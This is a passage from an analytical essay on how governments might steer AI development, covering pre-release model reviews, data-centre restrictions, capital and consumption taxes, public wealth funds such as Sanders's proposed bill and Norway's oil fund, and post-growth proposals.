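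Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. The description is partly fair, because after the June shutdown a developer who declined to take part would be taking a large risk. But a licensing law has published criteria and a right of appeal, and this arrangement has neither. The White House has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers and who has access to it. De Mooy accepts that some review is reasonable and points out that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, even when the government kept its own tests secret.

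A thirty-day review of each new model may delay AI by only a month in total, because developers can work on the next model during the review. If a developer finishes a model every four months, customers get each one a month later but still get a new one every four months. The delay grows only if the developer needs income or feedback from one release to build the next.

A review before release also does not stop a developer from using the model internally. AI could therefore keep helping with AI research, the core loop described earlier, while customers waited. To slow that loop, a government would have to restrict internal use or the supply of compute. The framework might change the direction of AI development if developers put more effort into security because they expect the government to test for it. It also gives officials, and the organisations they approve, access before everyone else.

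### Control or displacement

These cases can be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that politics can still constrain the industry. Abbott halted new grid connections for large data centres in the country's most important market with one letter, the Commerce Department ordered a leading developer to switch off its best models within hours, and the companies complied. Voters then elected critics of the industry despite enormous spending by some of its richest supporters.

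A sceptic would say that governments have only delayed or moved some projects, at a time when AI still matters little to the wider economy. New York gave up almost nothing, Texas began issuing permits again before its audit was finished, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. On this view, restraint requires little sacrifice now but will become much harder to sustain once a country that refuses AI falls visibly behind its rivals.

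The hopeful reading is right about what governments can do, but the sceptical reading fits the results so far better. No government in these cases has yet accepted a large, lasting loss of growth to restrain AI, so the cases leave open whether any would. Nearly all the state and federal measures were executive orders or letters, which governors and ministers could issue quickly and their successors can withdraw just as quickly. A law would last longer, but Pennsylvania's legislature had failed to pass one.

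Better data could go some way towards deciding between the two:

- What happens to a project after a town refuses it. Researchers could compare towns where a ban narrowly passed with towns where one narrowly failed, and check whether the same company built elsewhere and how much later.
- Whether chips are waiting for buildings. If sites and power are the main limit, unused chips will pile up, and restrictions on data centres will slow AI. If chips are the limit, blocking one site will mostly send them to another.
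- How much credible capacity the United States adds, compared with forecasts from before July 2026. Plans without land, money or a customer should not count.
- How long developers use new models internally before they release them, and whether government reviews lengthen that period.
- How much compute Chinese firms obtain for each dollar they spend, compared with American firms. A widening gap after a rule becomes stricter would be good evidence that the rule works.

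Texas may provide some of this evidence soon. Regulators are due to discuss ERCOT's findings on 17 December, the legislature meets in January, and Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. If she stops new projects and developers build the same capacity in neighbouring states within a few months, that would support the sceptical view. If construction falls nationally and she still keeps the pause, it would be the first real sign that an American government will give up a large amount of AI investment to get the terms it wants.

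## Steering by taxes and public ownership

Restrictions on sites, electricity and chips limit what AI companies can build, while taxes and public ownership change who owns it and who receives the income. Taxes and public ownership can also change the pace of growth, and the size of that effect depends on how the government uses the money.

### What a tax does to growth that feeds itself

In the fully automated economy described earlier, capital grows at the rate sA − δ, the reinvested share of output per unit of capital minus depreciation. If the government takes a share τ of the owners' income, they can reinvest only out of the rest:

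g = (1 − τ)sA − δ

With A = 0.5, s = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year without a tax. A 25 per cent tax reduces growth to 12.5 per cent if the recipients spend all the revenue. After twenty years of continuous compounding, output is 12 times its starting level with the tax and 55 times without it.

In an industrial economy, the same tax would leave the country with fewer machines and a lower income, but would hardly affect long-run growth. Trammell and Patel point out that once capital does all the work, a tax that reduces saving slows the growth of the whole economy. In the example, a tax rate of two thirds stops growth.

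The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on when the government wants the money. A 50 per cent tax raises twice as much as a 25 per cent tax at the start, but less than half as much after twenty years, because the economy grows by only 5 per cent a year under the higher tax. The rate that raises the most in year t is 1/(sAt), which is 33 per cent for year ten and 17 per cent for year twenty.

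The outcome is very different if a public fund invests the revenue. Suppose the fund, like the private owners, reinvests 60 per cent of its income, which comes from the tax and its own capital, and pays the rest to citizens. The economy still reinvests 60 per cent of its output and grows by 20 per cent a year, but the owners' capital grows by only 12.5 per cent. The fund owns half of all capital after nine years and 78 per cent after twenty, though by then the private owners are 12 times as rich as when they began. For about the first four years, citizens receive less than they would if the government paid out all the revenue, and after that they receive more.

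A strong loop therefore makes a lasting tax more powerful. If capital were less productive and the economy grew by only 3 per cent a year, the fund would need 21 years to reach half. But all these figures assume that owners do not save less because of the tax and cannot move their capital elsewhere.

### Why the tax might have to be global

Trammell and Patel argue for a tax on capital because they expect inequality to keep growing once accumulation no longer corrects itself. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. With full automation, the coefficient might settle at about 0.95, even if all owners saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

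In some ways such a tax would be easier to justify than taxes are now. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think inherited fortunes are less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. A land tax would not harm growth, since nobody can move land abroad or make less of it. But the tax cannot raise more than the land earns, and natural resources earn only a small share of income.

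One argument is that national taxes on capital would fail because owners could move their capital elsewhere. Most rich countries already tax income from capital less than wages, probably for this reason. Automation would make moving easier, because owners would replace their equipment more often and because a factory without workers can stand far from any town, perhaps eventually in international waters or in space.

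Suppose a tax haven in the example starts with 1 per cent of the world's capital and charges no tax, while every other country charges 25 per cent. If owners keep investing where they are, the haven takes about 61 years to catch up with the rest of the world combined. If they put all their new investment in the haven, it takes less than three years. No country could build power stations that fast, but the calculation shows that the movement of capital is a much greater threat to the tax than the haven's faster growth.

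Governments have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland had far more to lose than the United States. Trammell and Patel worry that a haven full of automated factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it and even threaten them militarily. They offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

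Countries have had mixed success in cooperating on company taxes. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent, but in 2025 the other G7 governments agreed that American companies should be exempt from its main rules. A global tax on AI capital would achieve little without the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. For now, however, a tax haven would need advanced chips as well as low taxes, and the few governments with authority over the chip makers could block its supply.

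### Who would pay

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax, even if every country adopted it. People save only if they expect a high enough return, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that, they spend more and invest less. Machines become scarcer until each one earns enough to cover the tax, and firms that pay more for machines have less left for wages.

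Suppose firms use 100 machines, and owners need 4 dollars a year from each to keep investing. If the government taxes each machine 1 dollar a year, firms must pay 5 dollars per machine, and at that price they want only 80. The tax raises 80 dollars, but wages fall by about 90. Of that, 80 dollars is the extra dollar firms pay for each remaining machine, and about 10 is what the other 20 machines had produced beyond their cost. Workers are therefore worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

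If machines can easily replace people, firms cut their use of machines even more when machines become more expensive, so output falls further. Albrecht therefore sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's argument, because their forecast of inequality relies on capital that accumulates easily, while their tax helps workers only if the amount of capital hardly responds to it. An agreement between governments would stop owners from moving capital abroad but not from consuming it.

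This objection is serious while people live mainly on wages. It matters much less if machines do nearly all the work, because little wage income is left to lose. The tax would still slow growth, as in the first example, but people without capital would gain from the tax for many years.

Albrecht doubts that the economy will ever reach that point. For capital to outgrow labour without limit, each additional machine has to earn more than its depreciation plus the return that savers require, however many machines there already are. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, it has to earn more than 33 per cent a year forever. That may overstate the difficulty, because the better chips that make old ones obsolete also let investors buy more computing for the same money. Albrecht accepts that rapid progress has both effects and does not claim to know which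 is larger.

The two sides are closer on consumption taxes. As in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, a constant tax on what people spend does not discourage investment. In the example, owners spend 40 per cent of output, so a tax that took half of this would give everyone else a fifth of output and leave growth at 20 per cent. Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay in January 2026 accepting that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would cause no inefficiency in an AK economy.

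They still prefer to tax capital, partly because the rich might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the consumption tax. Their main reason is political, since a consumption tax would leave the same few people with the machines and the power that comes with them. A government that worries mostly about poverty therefore has good reason to tax consumption, but if its concern is concentrated power, it has to address who owns the machines.

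### Cash, services or shares

How a government raises money is a separate question from what it gives people. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income.

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital | If a company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, whom an elected government taxes and regulates | The government may lose the tax |
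| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder | The state still receives its dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, as shareholders | Citizens still receive their dividends |

Private charity would give citizens less control than any of these. At the other extreme, citizens could own particular machines and be able to shut them off, much as workers can stop production by striking. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this would be very risky for important infrastructure and use it mainly to show how far citizen control could go.

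The state might have reasons to hand out shares instead of cash, even though people with a basic income could buy shares themselves. Some people might save too little or invest badly. One person's shares may also protect others, if widespread ownership makes it harder for a few people to dominate everyone. And a large fund can make investments that are closed to small savers.

Imas told Patel that he worries about a population that depends on a government cheque, because it then matters a great deal who is in power. Shares would give people property rights instead. But someone has to choose the shares, and if the government gave everyone a stake in today's leading AI developer, a robotics company might overtake that developer. Trammell suggested that the state could use a broad tax to buy shares at market prices, without singling out a few famous companies.

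In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare policies as AI progresses from a tool to a replacement for all essential work. They expect computers and robots to become the scarce input once AI can do everything, because software is easy to copy and hardware is not. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of hardware. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, might reduce inequality at first, but the share of income it taxes would eventually shrink towards zero.

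Of the policies Growiec and colleagues review, only universal basic capital changes who owns capital. Taxes on capital can equalise incomes just as well, provided the payments to citizens rise with capital income. Another proposal they discuss would cap the total number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds among citizens. This would let governments set the pace of growth and distribute its gains with one instrument. Because companies would pay before they built anything, the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on later profits.

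Their framework deliberately leaves out how people decide to save, so it cannot settle the dispute with Albrecht. They also assume that an equal cash payment does not in itself change inequality, whatever taxes fund it. That is true of the dollar gap between incomes but not of their ratio. If one person has 10 dollars and another has 90, and each receives 50, the second goes from having nine times as much as the first to a little over twice as much.

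### Public stakes in American AI companies

In 2026 politicians and AI companies in the United States began to discuss public ownership seriously. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a policy paper on 6 April that proposed a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reports that the paper also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

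OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by 9 June and stopped accepting new ones. The company has an obvious interest in citizens owning part of the industry, because they would then have a reason to want it to prosper.

AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump has said public stakes in AI companies would almost amount to "a partnership with the American public". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, which cites Semafor. These were remarks and reported discussions rather than a published plan,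 but the administration had already taken stakes in mineral, semiconductor and quantum computing companies.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which he introduced on 18 June. The bill would require any company with AI sales above 200 million dollars a year to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of its equity. It covers chip makers, data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI developers. Companies such as Google, which do much else besides AI, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest.

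Because companies would pay in shares, the initial tax would take none of the cash they need for chips. But raising money later would become more expensive, because the fund would receive a free share for every new one sold. Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars, half of it owned by the fund, raises another 10 billion from investors. The fund's stake grows from 50 to 55 billion, and the earlier private owners' stake shrinks from 50 to 45 billion. AI developers rely heavily on outside investors, so this rule could slow them more than the initial tax, and they might borrow more to avoid it.

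Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly 7 trillion dollars and could pay out 5 per cent a year, or 350 billion dollars. Paying each American 1,000 dollars a year would use almost all of that, leaving almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. The fund must make its payments without selling shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends, and companies that lose money rarely pay any. The fund could press profitable companies to pay more, but they would then have less to reinvest.

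A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, so it could press one developer to slow down but could not arrange for all of them to slow down together. This limit would matter most if competition drives the developers.

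The Center Square quotes critics who expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its headquarters abroad through a foreign takeover would often still count as American for tax purposes, but founders could still start their next company in another country. TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

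### Norway's oil fund

Supporters of public ownership often point to Norway. Its government taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, owns part of the industry directly, and puts the proceeds into a fund that invests only abroad. The fund is now worth about 2.3 trillion dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Norwegian governments aim to spend an average of about 3 per cent of it a year, a rule they have broadly kept to. At the fund's current size, that is roughly 12,000 dollars a year per Norwegian, spent on public services.

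Norway's oil fund shows that a state can tax an industry heavily, invest the money and share the returns for decades. But this worked largely because oil fields cannot move. A company that wants Norwegian oil has to accept Norwegian taxes, while an AI company has more choice about where to operate.

Norway's fund is also a poor model for controlling companies. It invests in thousands of them and limits its stake in any one to 10 per cent, whereas Sanders wants half. But small stakes are enough to share in growth, and a government with no AI industry to tax could buy them in foreign companies. It would have to save the money first, which is hard for poor countries.

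Alaska's oil fund pays residents directly, and state politicians decide the amount each year. The payment was 3,284 dollars in 2022 and 1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. Alaskans have kept the dividend for decades but cannot count on its size, which supports Imas's worry about depending on a government cheque.

### Whether the means must exist first

In the example, the public fund owns half of all capital nine years after the tax begins, whether it begins now or in 2040, so the arithmetic alone sets no deadline for the tax. But many people who favour these policies think governments have to introduce them before the owners of AI become too powerful to tax. Delay also makes it harder for a government to afford shares. If the value of AI companies grows by 20 per cent a year and the government's revenue by 3 per cent, a stake that costs one year's revenue today will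 cost about 4.6 years' revenue in a decade.

The case for acting early therefore rests mostly on politics. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge argued that once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, nobody can rise by working or investing better, so those who are rich at that point, and their heirs, stay rich. Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, disputes the prediction that wealth will stay unequal forever.

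Alexander replies that voters tolerate great fortunes partly because capitalism needs them to produce growth. Voters might be less generous to immortal plutocrats who do not work, and heavy enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal. He considers this outcome pretty likely. He also offers more speculative reasons for doubt. For instance, rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children, though he admits this would not help much because others would keep theirs intact.

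On this view, a tax can come later as long as democracy survives. Alexander thinks that people worried about inequality would add little to the existing campaign for a wealth tax. He suggests that they ask instead whom an AI system will obey if its developer and the government disagree. He argues that the White House could easily get companies to change the rule on this now, and that the change might matter enormously later.

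Trammell and Patel also believe that democracy could outlast the need for workers. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from their jobs and now have to get at the gym. They suggest that AI may spread the ability to cause destruction more widely, which could give ordinary people a new kind of leverage. In a comment under the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objects that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state run by machines. Governments would also have a strong reason to control a population that could make such weapons. The objection is convincing, and it leaves democracy dependent on law, elections and control of the armed forces.

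Norway's history suggests that governments need some of their means of steering growth early, but not all. The state claimed the seabed in 1963, six years before the first big oil discovery. It introduced its special oil tax only in 1975, after prices had soared and companies had invested. Parliament created its oil fund in 1990. Norway could wait because the oil stayed where it was and the state never lost the power to enforce its laws.

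AI-driven growth could remove both of these advantages. Governments can set tax rates later, but they need to know who owns AI companies and to agree on capital taxes before any tax haven becomes too strong to pressure. The agreement is the most urgent, because it depends on a few governments' current power over havens and chip supplies, which they may lose. A fund can start small and grow, as long as nobody who could abolish it wants to.

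### Giving up growth as the goal

All of these schemes share out the proceeds of growth. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) instead argue that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that extra income adds little to well-being once people have enough, and that economic activity is hard to separate from environmental damage. They think an economy that pursues endless growth will produce AI that does the same.

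They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one objective to an extreme. They draw on the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut", whose inner edge marks what people need and whose outer edge marks what the planet can bear. To stay between the two, they propose compute budgets and caps on resource use, including the energy used by data centres. They would also turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or have governments run AI development jointly.

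The case for energy caps is much better supported than the claim that AI will pursue growth because its makers do. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners often produce more instead of using less energy, and an energy cap limits this. If chips became twice as efficient every two years, computing could double every two years on a fixed energy budget, much more slowly than it does now. As for AI's goals, developers train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise national income, and a non-profit laboratory could also build a system with dangerous goals.

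O'Neill and colleagues recognise that companies are in an arms race, and propose to address it through common ownership and international cooperation. They do not explain why a country that expects its rivals to keep growing would agree. Their programme needs at least as much cooperation as a global capital tax and offers governments less in return, because a cap gives up some of the growth that a tax would draw revenue from.

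They also want a wealth tax, and either a basic income or guaranteed jobs in fields such as care and teaching. A country could pay for either one without fast growth if it redistributed enough of what it already produces.
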